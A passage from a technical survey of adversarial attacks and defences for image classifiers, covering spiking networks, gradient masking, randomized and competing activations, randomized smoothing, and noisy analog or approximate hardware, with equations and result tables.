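PGD and Auto-PGD were still making progress after hundreds of steps, even with ASSG. One possible reason is that PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves as far at each step as one whose gradient keeps the same sign.

Wang and colleagues therefore designed Stable Adaptive PGD, or SA-PGD. If gₖ is the gradient at step k, the attack keeps two running sums for each pixel:

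$$m_k = \beta_m m_{k-1} + \frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|_1}, \qquad v_k = \beta_v v_{k-1} + \frac{g_k^2}{\|g_k^2\|_1}.$$

The sum m grows when successive gradients agree and stays small when they cancel, while v grows either way. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the next image is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + \operatorname{clip}\big(\eta_k\, m_k/\sqrt{v_k},\,-\eta_k,\,\eta_k\big)\Big).$$

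Pixels with consistent gradients move up to the full step size η, and the others move less. A version without the clipping did well in short attacks but did worse than Auto-PGD in long ones.

### What the stronger attack finds

Most of the targets were 19-layer SEW-ResNets, which Wang and colleagues trained in four ways. Ordinary adversarial training used 5-step PGD at 8/255. One variant also limited how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, and another added a penalty that makes the input gradient sparse, so that few pixels affect the output. The fourth method, TRADES, balances clean accuracy against the difference between the outputs for clean and attacked images. The network for CIFAR10-DVS was a VGG-9. That dataset contains CIFAR-10 images captured with an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The table gives clean accuracy and the success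 rates of attacks at 8/255, both in percent.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Training surrogate, Auto-PGD | HART, Auto-PGD | ASSG, Auto-PGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 78.7 | 75.4 | 77.2 | 84.1 | 88.4 |
| | Stretch limit | 80.0 | 70.8 | 73.2 | 81.5 | 86.4 |
| | Sparse gradient | 77.9 | 60.8 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 77.0 |
| | TRADES | 81.1 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 75.9 | 79.6 |
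| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 51.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| | Stretch limit | 55.4 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| | Sparse gradient | 52.1 | 82.8 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| | TRADES | 57.1 | 84.3 | 86.1 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Ordinary | 79.7 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 47.0 | 49.1 |
| | Stretch limit | 82.5 | 35.2 | 34.0 | 42.5 | 44.6 |
| | Sparse gradient | 79.4 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 42.5 | 43.6 |
| | TRADES | 76.6 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 36.2 | 36.8 |

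For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, the better gradient raised the attack's success rate from 75.4% to 88.4%. The paper doesn't say whether these rates cover all images or only those the network had classified correctly. Depending on the definition, the network's robust accuracy fell from 19–25% to 9–12%, so about half of its apparent robustness was due to the weaker attack.

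When Wang and colleagues ran SA-PGD with the best single sharpness for the whole network, the attack's success rate was 84.0%, compared with 75.1% for the training surrogate. Letting each neuron have its own sharpness, as ASSG does, added another 4.4 points. Researchers who can't implement ASSG could therefore still get a much better test by tuning one number.

Measured robustness fell most for parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and compute each time step's potential as a learned mixture of the inputs from all time steps. On CIFAR-10, HART fooled a network of these neurons on only 43% to 45% of images, which would make it look the most robust of the directly encoded networks in the study. ASSG with SA-PGD fooled the same network on 98.6%. HART's gradient was probably wrong for these neurons, because its derivation assumes a particular kind of neuron. Even the surrogate gradient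 used in training reached 78.6%, so an evaluator who tried more than one gradient would have noticed the problem.

The success rates may still understate how vulnerable the networks are. They kept rising slowly after 1,000 attack steps, and stronger settings of the D term raised the 88.4% rate to 89.3%. The attack succeeded less often, at 79.7%, on a network that ran for eight time steps instead of four. That network may be more robust, or the attack may be harder to optimize because the gradient has to travel back through twice as many time steps. The experiment doesn't show which.

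Networks with Poisson input are an exception to the general pattern. On CIFAR-10, HART succeeded 63.6% of the time and ASSG 62.8%, compared with 88.4% for the same kind of network with direct encoding. Clean accuracy was also about 7 points lower. The attack averaged each gradient over 10 random draws and ran for 50 steps. With only four time steps, the random variation in a mid-grey pixel's average is about eight times the attacker's budget, so 10 draws may be too few. Any real resistance probably comes from the random input rather than the spiking neurons, because the directly encoded network had the same kind of neurons.

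### Comparing spiking and conventional networks

Wang and colleagues showed that earlier studies overestimated the robustness of spiking networks, but they tested no conventional networks for comparison. The transfer experiments by Xu and colleagues come closer to a comparison because they include direct attacks on both types at a budget of 0.031. The strongest of four attacks fooled a VGG-16 trained with spikes on 89.9% of images and a conventional VGG-16 on 83.9%. It fooled a spiking residual network on 92.0% and a conventional one on 98.3%.

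These numbers aren't evidence that either spiking or conventional networks are more robust. The two residual networks had different designs, and the spiking one was 11 percentage points less accurate on clean images. The attack on the conventional VGG-16 must also have been weak, since Gupta and Ajanthan's PGD attack reduced a network of that type to almost zero accuracy.

The gap is clearer after adversarial training, although the figures come from different studies. The conventional CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues and Gu and colleagues trained against PGD kept 46% and 44% accuracy under attack at about 8/255. The best spiking network in the table above kept between 18% and 23%. It was also less accurate on clean images than Mądry and colleagues' network, so higher clean accuracy doesn't explain its lower robustness.

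The training method may cause this gap. Current methods for spiking networks make adversarial examples with 5 to 10 PGD steps and the training surrogate, and Wang and colleagues' results show that such examples are far from the worst ones. Thermometer encoding had the same problem. Adversarial training with ASSG might close part of the gap, but it would take more compute.

Converted networks have a different weakness, since an attacker can ignore the spikes and make adversarial examples on a conventional network. Xu and colleagues tested four converted networks, and examples made on a conventional network of the same family succeeded on 98.1% to 99.1% of images. Examples made on spiking networks did worse in every case, even when the attacker used the target itself. This is a sign of gradient masking, so an evaluation of a converted network should always include an attack through a conventional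 copy.

Networks trained with spikes share fewer weaknesses with conventional ones. Adversarial examples made on conventional networks fooled the SEW-ResNet at most 15.2% of the time, although direct attacks on it succeeded 92.0% of the time.

### Do sparse gradients protect a network?

Some researchers argue that spiking networks resist attack because their input gradients contain many zeros. The argument has a sound basis for a linear function. If k inputs have equal influence and the rest have none, an attacker who may change each input by up to ε can shift the output √k times as much as a typical random change of the same size. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this factor is about 55 if all the values have equal influence and about 5.5 if only 1% of them do.

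A spiking network isn't linear, though. Its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so researchers count zeros in a surrogate gradient instead. A zero there may mean that a pixel has no influence, or that the surrogate was too narrow to capture it.

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2026) interprets gradient sparsity as real protection. Luu and Luu trained SEW-ResNets on CIFAR-10 without any defence and attacked them with 7-step PGD at 8/255. The largest network kept 40.6% accuracy, compared with a published figure of 22.7% for an adversarially trained spiking network. They then made the gradients less sparse by replacing max pooling, which passes the gradient only to the largest value in each small region, with average pooling. Accuracy under PGD fell by about 7 to 9 points, while clean accuracy rose by about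 2.

An undefended network that beats an adversarially trained one by 18 points is suspicious, and Luu and Luu acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their results. They checked that the size of the gradients stayed stable, but not that the gradients pointed in the right direction. Xu and colleagues' undefended SEW-ResNet-18 kept only about 6% accuracy under Auto-PGD with a perturbation size of 0.031 and a good surrogate gradient, while Luu and Luu's kept 34.3% under their shorter attack.

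The two networks did encode their inputs differently. Luu and Luu used phase coding, which turns each pixel into something like a binary number, so that a spike at the first time step is worth 1/2, a spike at the second is worth 1/4, and so on. This adds another step function between the image and the network, and the paper describes no substitute gradient for it.

The pooling result is also ambiguous, because max pooling reduces the effect of small changes but can also give the attacker an incomplete gradient. When neurons output only 0 or 1, several values in a region often tie for the largest, and software usually sends the whole gradient to one of them. An attacker who wants to turn the output off has to change all the tied values, but gets a gradient for only one.

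Luu and Luu also report that Spiking-ResNets, an older design, don't show the same resilience. On CIFAR-100, the 34-layer version kept only 1.6% accuracy under PGD. But these networks had barely 20% clean accuracy to begin with. The 18-layer version also kept nearly half of its clean accuracy, a larger share than the matching SEW-ResNet did. The contrast between the two designs is therefore too inconsistent to support a theory about sparsity.

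The best evidence for a real effect comes from the attack designed to overcome vanishing gradients. With the training surrogate and Auto-PGD, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 14.6 points lower for the network with the sparsity penalty than for ordinary adversarial training. With ASSG and SA-PGD, it was 11.4 points lower. So perhaps a fifth of the advantage on CIFAR-10 was gradient masking, and the rest has survived so far. The sparsity penalty also gave the lowest success rate of the four methods on CIFAR-100, but not on the event-camera data. Because the advantage comes from a training penalty and is measured against other adversarially trained spiking networks, it doesn't support a claim that spiking networks are inherently robust.

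### Keeping neurons away from the threshold

Two recent defences try to reduce the number of neurons close to firing. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, add a penalty for the share of membrane potentials that fall where the surrogate is above zero. If the potentials in a layer follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, measured from the threshold, and the surrogate covers distances up to γ, that share is

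$$\Omega = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu+\gamma}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\gamma}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network had 91.6% clean accuracy and 20.6% accuracy under PGD. The sparsity penalty alone gave 8.6% under the same attack.

In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalize potentials within a fixed margin of the threshold and add noise to the neurons. They show that if random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs a potential at distance d from the threshold, the neuron changes its output with probability Φ(−d/σ). For σ = 0.1, this is 31% at a distance of 0.05 but about 0.1% at a distance of 0.3. However, an attacker's changes aren't random and can push many neurons in a harmful direction at once.

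Both defences could make a network more robust and also mask its gradient. A neuron far from its threshold needs a larger push to change its output, and the usual surrogate is nearly or exactly zero there, so an attacker gets less information about how to push it. Testing with PGD and a fixed surrogate can't separate these effects. ASSG would be a more informative test because it widens the surrogate for neurons that stay far from the threshold, which undoes the masking but leaves any real protection in place. An attack on the noisy neurons would also need to average over random draws.

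### Attacks on event data

Attacks succeed much less often on CIFAR10-DVS than on ordinary images, but the perturbation budgets aren't comparable. Software usually collects an event camera's output into frames, where each pixel's value is the number of events at that point. If the frames hold raw counts, a change of 8/255 is about 3% of one event. No camera could record such a change, and it may be far smaller, relative to the signal, than the same budget on a photograph.

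Lun and colleagues also studied frames in which each pixel is simply on or off, as many spiking chips require. The attacker has to flip whole pixels, and the budget is the number of flips. Their Sparse Dynamic Attack works as follows:

1. Use the surrogate gradient to find pixels that should lower the correct class's lead if flipped, and shortlist those with the largest gradients.
2. Flip each shortlisted pixel on its own, run the real network, and record how much the lead changes.
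3. Keep the flips that help, and repeat with a longer shortlist until the network gives a wrong answer.
4. Undo the least useful flips for as long as the answer stays wrong.

The second step matters because flipping a pixel is a large change, and a gradient is a poor predictor of its effect. On 100 correctly classified CIFAR10-DVS recordings, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with fewer than 800 flips, or 0.24% of the pixels. With no limit on flips, it succeeded every time and needed a median of 303, compared with 491 for an earlier attack, SpikeFool. On a dataset of hand gestures, the new attack succeeded 52% of the time with fewer than 800 flips. Lun and colleagues had no conventional baseline for these tests, so the results show only that sparse attacks exist.

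Counting flips is also an awkward way to measure changes in timing. Moving an event from one frame to the next flips two pixels, although the number of events stays the same. An attacker who may only shift events in time therefore faces a different limit from one who may add or delete them, and robustness to one attacker doesn't imply robustness to the other.

### Proofs for spiking networks

Certificates don't depend on a surrogate gradient. Lun and colleagues note that researchers have extended two certification methods from conventional networks to spiking ones. Randomized smoothing derives its guarantee from a network's outputs on many noisy copies of an input. Interval bound propagation replaces each input value with the range the attacker could give it, then computes the range of every later quantity in the network.

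The neuron traced in the previous section, for example, keeps 90% of its potential at each step, has a threshold of 1 and receives a constant input of 0.50. Suppose the attacker can raise or lower the input by up to 0.02 at every step. The potential can reach at most 0.988 by the second step, so the neuron can't fire early. At the third step it is at least 1.30, so the neuron must fire, and at the fourth it is at most 0.89. Over these four steps, the neuron therefore fires only at the third, whatever the attacker does.

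With a limit of 0.03, the potential at the second step could be anywhere from 0.89 to 1.01. The neuron may or may not fire, so the calculation has to carry both possibilities forward. In a large network, these uncertain neurons accumulate across layers and time steps until the method cannot rule out a wrong answer even where none exists.

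## Do random or competing activations protect a network?

Several designs are meant to make a network's activations hard for an attacker to predict. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of units on every run. In the k-winners-take-all activation, which is deterministic, units compete so closely that a tiny change to the image can switch some off and others on. Other designs add random noise to the weights or activations.

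### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, started from game theory. An attacker who knows exactly which network will classify an image can prepare the best attack on it, so the defender should choose the network at random, like a player of rock-paper-scissors. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) does this to a network that is already trained. Each layer works as follows:

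1. Divide the size of each activation by the layer's total, which gives unit j the probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|.
2. Draw r times from the units with these probabilities, so that the same unit can come up more than once.
3. Set every unit that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each remaining activation by its chance of surviving, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

The last step keeps each unit's average output unchanged. Suppose four units output 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the layer draws four times. The strongest unit survives in 87% of runs, with its output raised from 4 to 4.6. The weakest survives in 34%, with its output raised from 1 to 2.9.

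Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. The table gives percent accuracy under an iterated attack that moved each pixel by up to 1/255 per step.

| Network | Source of the gradient | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Itself | 89.8 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 31.0 |
| SAP | Itself, average of 10 draws | 83.3 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| SAP | Ordinary network | 83.3 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 50.8 |

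The third row shows a familiar sign of gradient masking, although SAP looks very effective in the second row. An attacker who ignored the pruning did far more damage than one who accounted for it. Dhillon and colleagues noticed this and explained that attacks on SAP are noisier and require much more computation. They estimated that averaging 1,000 draws for a single gradient would take about six hours for 512 images on eight GPUs.

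Athalye and colleagues also averaged only 10 draws per step, and they reduced SAP's accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 (just under 4/255) and 0% at 0.031. So the number of draws can't explain the difference between 76.7% and 9%. The number of steps probably explains part of it, because the original attack took only four steps at this budget, while Athalye and colleagues ran at least 100 in their attacks generally. They also fixed a numerical fault that made the gradient explode, which occurred because step 4 of the algorithm divides by a number close to zero when a unit is very weak.

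This fault may also explain why only SAP worked, a question Dhillon and colleagues left open. They tried other kinds of randomness on the same network, including dropout (which drops all units with equal probability), noise in the weights, noise in the activations and random pruning of weights, but none made it more robust. SAP is the only one of these methods whose rescaling depends on the image, so only SAP puts an unstable division into the gradient the attacker follows.

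### How averaging recovers a gradient

Averaging over random draws, known as expectation over transformation (EOT), works because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, and each random draw adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 5. PGD needs only the sign. The average of n draws has a standard deviation of 5/√n, so its sign is right with probability

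$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n}{5}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table also gives the effect of one step on a linear loss, if every pixel has the same signal and noise, as a share of what a perfect gradient would achieve.

| Draws | Correct sign | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 74% | 47% |
| 25 | 84% | 68% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% |

With a single draw, the attack barely beats a coin toss on each pixel, but it still makes some progress.

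A long attack also averages out some of the randomness. If the true gradient stays the same, 100 small steps with one new draw each will move a pixel in the right direction overall about 95% of the time, ignoring the limit on the perturbation, but four steps are too few to do this. An evaluation of a random network should therefore report the number of draws and steps, and show that accuracy stops falling when either increases.

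### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced the usual ReLU activation with a contest. In each layer, the k largest values pass through unchanged and all the others become zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A single sparsity ratio γ sets k for every layer, so γ = 0.1 keeps the top 10% of the units.

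In a layer with four units that keeps only the k = 2 largest values, (0.90, 0.51, 0.50, 0.10) becomes (0.90, 0.51, 0, 0). If the third value rises by 0.02, the output becomes (0.90, 0, 0.52, 0). If a unit in the next layer gives the second input a weight of 3 and the third a weight of −3, their combined contribution drops from 1.53 to −1.56, although no value changed by more than 0.02 before the selection. The swap then changes which units are kept in later layers too.

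Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a wide enough layer with random weights, even small changes to the input are very likely to change the set of winners. The resulting jumps in the layer's output are larger when γ is small, because the units competing for the last winning place then have larger values. The network remains trainable because jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the image changes. To reach a γ below 0.2, training starts with a larger γ and reduces it gradually.

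Xiao and colleagues designed k-winners-take-all to mask the gradient, unlike most of the designs in this literature. They wanted adversarial examples that are "evasive rather than eliminated". They argued that backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) would fail because an attacker would need a smooth substitute in every layer and the errors would build up. The new activation beat ReLU in all their white-box tests.

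Tramèr and colleagues attacked two of the published ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both with γ = 0.1. The claimed accuracy was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, but the loss jumped up and down without rising reliably. The cause was visible in a plot of the class scores near a clean image, where the scores stayed almost flat, jumped to a new level after a change of well under 0.1%, and then stayed flat again. The gradient gives the slope of one flat piece but no information about the jumps.

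Their solution was to estimate the slope over a wider area. They describe measuring the loss L at random points around the image, which amounts to an estimate of the form

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{L(x+\delta_i)-L(x-\delta_i)}{2\sigma^2}\,\delta_i,$$

where each δᵢ is random noise with standard deviation σ = 8/255. If the loss is higher on one side of the image than on the other, the estimate points towards that side, however jagged the surface is in between. The formula printed in the paper averages gradients at the random points instead. That would miss the jumps, so the description in the text is probably the accurate one.

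With 100 steps and 20,000 random points per step, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The second result is more damaging because it suggests that the activation makes adversarial training worse, as Tramèr and colleagues conclude. By comparison, the ReLU-based ResNet-18 that Gu and colleagues trained adversarially kept 43.9% accuracy under PGD at almost the same budget. Adversarial training probably failed here, as with thermometer encoding, because the attack used in training was too weak.

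### Attacks through a substitute network

An attacker without access to the network's weights can avoid the jumps. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested this with transfer attacks from a small conventional substitute network. In the weaker version, the substitute learned from the training images' original labels. In the stronger, adaptive version, it learned from labels the target network gave those images, and so learned to imitate the target.

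The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for an ordinary ResNet-56 and one with k-winners-take-all activations. The attack is an untargeted iterative method that adds momentum to each step. The accuracies seem to cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, since some accuracies under the weakest attacks are higher than the network's clean accuracy.

| Labels for the substitute | Share of training data | Ordinary | k-winners-take-all |
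|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 38.4 | 38.5 |
| From the target | 1% | 79.3 | 77.5 |
| From the target | 25% | 59.7 | 33.9 |
| From the target | 50% | 42.6 | 18.5 |
| From the target | 75% | 39.2 | 14.9 |
| From the target | 100% | 25.9 | 13.5 |

The activation makes no difference when the substitute learns from the original labels. When the substitute learns from the target and the attacker has at least a quarter of the training data, the k-winners-take-all network is easier to fool by 12 to 26 points. Mahmood and colleagues call its performance about the same or slightly worse, and attribute the shortfall to its lower clean accuracy. But clean accuracy was only about 5 points lower, which seems too small a difference to explain these gaps.

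The jumps may be part of the reason. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that large fluctuations could create adversarial examples close to images that a smoother network would classify confidently. But the effect isn't general, since on Fashion-MNIST the two kinds of network were within 6 points of each other under the same attack.

### Networks trained with noise

SAP adds randomness to a network that has already been trained, but other designs also add noise during training. Training with noise can change what the network learns, so it could make the network more robust even if an attacker averages the noise away.

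*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes the random self-ensemble, a design by Liu and colleagues that adds Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer during both training and inference. The first layer has one noise level and the rest have another. Dhillon and colleagues found that adding noise to the activations of an already trained network gave no benefit when the attacker averaged over random draws of the noise. If the self-ensemble is more robust, the benefit therefore probably comes from training with the noise. To test this, one could switch off the noise after training and attack the resulting deterministic network.

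Parametric noise injection replaces a value v, which may be a weight or an activation, with

$$\tilde v = v + \alpha\,\eta,$$

where η is Gaussian noise scaled to the spread of the values in that layer and α is learned. The method always includes adversarial training, so the matched baseline is an adversarially trained network without noise, which turned out to be more robust when Popovic and colleagues averaged PGD's gradients over the noise.

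The noisy networks had higher clean accuracy. At a training budget of 4/255, the baseline classified 78.1% of clean images correctly, and the noisy versions classified between 79.8% and 82.5% correctly. One would expect this combination of higher clean accuracy and lower robustness if the noise had weakened the adversarial examples used in training.

Averaging over random draws isn't enough if the attack takes only one step. With 25 draws, one noisy ResNet-50 was still about a point ahead of the baseline under FGSM but almost 3 points behind under 10-step PGD. Every noisy version of a transformer was also ahead under FGSM and behind under PGD, though the attack there averaged only five draws.

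Stochastic local winner-take-all networks combine noise with competition. They divide each layer into small groups, and only one unit per group passes on its value. The deterministic version always picks the unit with the largest value, while the stochastic version picks at random but favours larger values. If two units output 1.0 and 0.8 and the softmax of these values sets the odds, the larger is picked only 55% of the time. Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis made strong claims for this design in 2021, but focused on networks with adversarial training. High accuracy in that setting can't show that the competition itself provides the protection. Showing that requires comparing the network with an adversarially trained ReLU network, under an attack that averages over enough random draws to overcome the nearly even odds in every group.

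In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNet, a conventional network with a fixed front end modelled on the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Filters in the front end respond to edges at different angles, and the network then adds noise that grows with the strength of the response, as it does in real neurons. They also tested the network with the noise switched off after training, and report that most of the gain from the noise remained. This is better evidence than a test with the noise on, because randomness can't mislead an attacker once the noise is off. It suggests that the later layers learned during training to rely on features that survive noise.

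### When does unpredictability help?

Randomness can make a network more robust even against a perfect attacker. Suppose a defender has two networks that both classify an image correctly. One perturbation fools only the first network, another fools only the second, and no allowed perturbation fools both. The attacker could always fool either network if the defender used it alone. If the defender instead picks one of the two with equal probability after the attacker has chosen a perturbation, the attacker succeeds only half the time.

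Randomness protects a network only if the possible versions of the network have different weaknesses, and mostly they don't. Athalye and colleagues also tested stochastic activation pruning (SAP) under a stricter rule, which counted an attack as successful only if the network gave a wrong answer in all 10 runs. Accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031 was still below 10%, so most of the attacked images fooled nearly every version of the network pruning could produce.

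Larger random changes might produce networks with fewer weaknesses in common, but they make clean images harder to classify. Mahmood and colleagues tested a defence that applies a random sequence of distortions, such as swirling, blurring or colour changes, to each image. A version with four kinds of distortion raised accuracy under their strongest substitute attack on CIFAR-10 from 25.9% to 44.3%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 18 points. When the attacker had only a quarter of the training data, the same defence did 7 points worse than no defence.

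Randomness hinders query-based attacks like the Boundary Attack, so Mahmood and colleagues left such attacks out of their study. Randomness makes the task harder for an attacker who sees only the outputs, but that doesn't show that adversarial examples are rare.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also support a proof. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classify every copy and return the most common answer. If the winning class has a probability p above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 size smaller than

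$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

If the boundary between two classes is flat and the image lies at a distance d from it, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ). Solving for d gives the formula σΦ⁻¹(p), which is how far the attacker has to move the image before the two classes tie. Cohen and colleagues proved that for a boundary of any other shape and the same p, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

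With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The radius is proportional to σ, so a large radius requires a lot of noise. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74, and covering that distance would require a σ of about 0.75 even with p = 0.99. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, that much noise would hide almost everything in the picture.

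The method also needs many samples, because p has to be estimated. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, one can say with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.375 when σ = 0.25. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 0.95. An ordinary network would rarely answer so consistently under this much noise, so the developer has to train it on noisy images, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean ones.

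On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5. That distance is small for such large images, since spreading it evenly over a standard 224 by 224 pixel image changes each colour value by about a third of 1/255.

The certificate doesn't depend on the network's architecture, so it gives no advantage to capsules, spikes or competing units. It also doesn't automatically extend to designs like SAP, because the proof requires that moving the image moves every noisy copy by the same amount. Random changes inside the network don't generally meet this requirement.

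### Repeated attempts

Smoothing gets its guarantee by averaging over many random draws, so its answer hardly varies from one run to the next. A network that makes a single random draw for each answer can classify the same image differently each time. If an altered image fools it 5% of the time, its measured accuracy on that image is 95%, but an attacker who can submit the image 45 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A deterministic network that classified the same image correctly would do so every time.

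Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues make this argument in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They recommend that designers of white-box defences avoid randomness where possible, because a deterministic version is easier to test and a defence that works should lose little without it. If an attacker can keep trying, an image should count as safe only if the network classifies it correctly on every attempt. Athalye and colleagues' stricter rule for SAP instead counted an image as safe if the network was right even once in 10 runs.

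## Does the noise of analog and photonic hardware protect a network?

Designers add random activations and injected noise to a network deliberately, but analog chips are noisy anyway because they do arithmetic with physical quantities such as electric current or light, and the results are always slightly off. Some researchers claim that these errors protect a network without added overhead.

### How a crossbar multiplies

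Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. A digital chip must repeatedly move the weights from memory to the processor, which takes time and energy. Analog in-memory computing does the arithmetic inside the memory instead. The memory is a grid of wires called a crossbar, with a small device at each crossing. Each device's conductance, or how easily it lets current through, represents a weight.

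The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its voltage times its conductance. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents that meet in a column add up. The current in column j is therefore

$$I_j = \sum_i V_i\,G_{ij},$$

where Vᵢ is the voltage on row i and Gᵢⱼ is the conductance at the crossing. Suppose a column has two devices with conductances of 50 and 100 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. Each device passes 10 microamps, so the column delivers 20. If the conductances come out as 53 and 97 when the chip stores the weights, the column delivers 20.3.

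Errors like this one stay the same from run to run, and so do the distortions that wire resistance causes in the currents. Fixed errors produce a slightly different network, which an attacker with access to the chip can measure. Other errors change on every run, because conductances fluctuate while the chip reads them and the surrounding circuits add electrical noise. An attacker can't predict this noise but can average over it.

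### Attacks that ignore the hardware

Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated three crossbar designs. They used a small neural network, trained on circuit simulations, to predict the current from each column. Each simulated crossbar appears to give the same output whenever it gets the same input, so they tested the effect of fixed errors rather than random noise.

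The table shows percent accuracy under 30 steps of PGD for the least accurate of the three designs, whose currents were off by 26% on average. In the fourth column, the attacker computed the adversarial examples on an exact digital copy of the network. In the last column, the attacker ran each image through the simulated crossbar, then computed the gradient as if the arithmetic were exact, much as in BPDA.

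| Dataset | Budget | Digital network | Crossbar, attacked through a digital copy | Crossbar, attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 19.6 | 55.0 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | 5.8 | 28.5 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 0.4 | 10.3 | 0.8 |

On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, the crossbar's lead over the digital network was 35 points when the attacker ignored the hardware and 9 points when the attacker used it. At 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, the lead fell from 17 points to just over 1. The crossbar also lowered clean accuracy, from 92.4% to 88.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.4% to 55.5% on CIFAR-100.

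Attacks that used only the network's outputs removed the advantage. When the attacker trained substitute networks on the crossbar's outputs, the crossbar's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.3% at 4/255, while the digital network kept 18.9% under the corresponding attack. The crossbar did better against Square Attack, with 71.2% accuracy to the digital network's 9.3%, but the attacker had run the search on the digital copy. Roy and colleagues took this result as evidence that the hardware must be changing the network's decisions themselves, since Square Attack doesn't use gradients, but it was only a transfer test. In a shorter search on a simulated crossbar of the second design, that crossbar kept 66.6% and the digital network 67.5%.

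Roy and colleagues also tested two software defences with attacks not designed for them. At a perturbation size of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, rounding the input to 4 bits gave 55.3% accuracy, about the same as the crossbar, and stochastic activation pruning gave 64.3%. Attacks designed for these defences defeat them, so a good score on this kind of test is little evidence of robustness.

*Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2021) argues that a network resists attack better when the crossbar it runs on has larger errors. This is almost certainly true, up to a point, if the attacker designs the attack on a digital copy of the network, because larger errors make the copy a worse substitute for the chip.

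### Multiplying inexactly to save energy

Designers can also build errors into digital chips. *Defensive Approximation* (2020) replaced the exact multipliers in two convolutional networks with simpler ones that use up to 50% less energy. The survey *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2022) explains that the size of the error depends on the numbers being multiplied, and that the errors spread through the whole network. *Defensive Approximation* reports that robustness to transfer attacks rose by up to 99% for LeNet-5, a small network for recognizing digits, and by up to 87% for the larger AlexNet.

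These attacks came from exact versions of the network or from other substitutes, and there is a simple reason why they might fail. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation stops as soon as the image crosses into a wrong class, so a small disturbance can push the image back. Suppose the wrong class leads by a margin m on the exact network, and the hardware shifts that margin by a bell-shaped error with standard deviation σ. The correct answer returns with probability

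$$\Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 46% if m is a tenth of σ, but only 2% if m is twice σ. An attacker who doesn't know which multiplier the chip contains can therefore compensate by pushing the image further past the boundary, if the budget allows.

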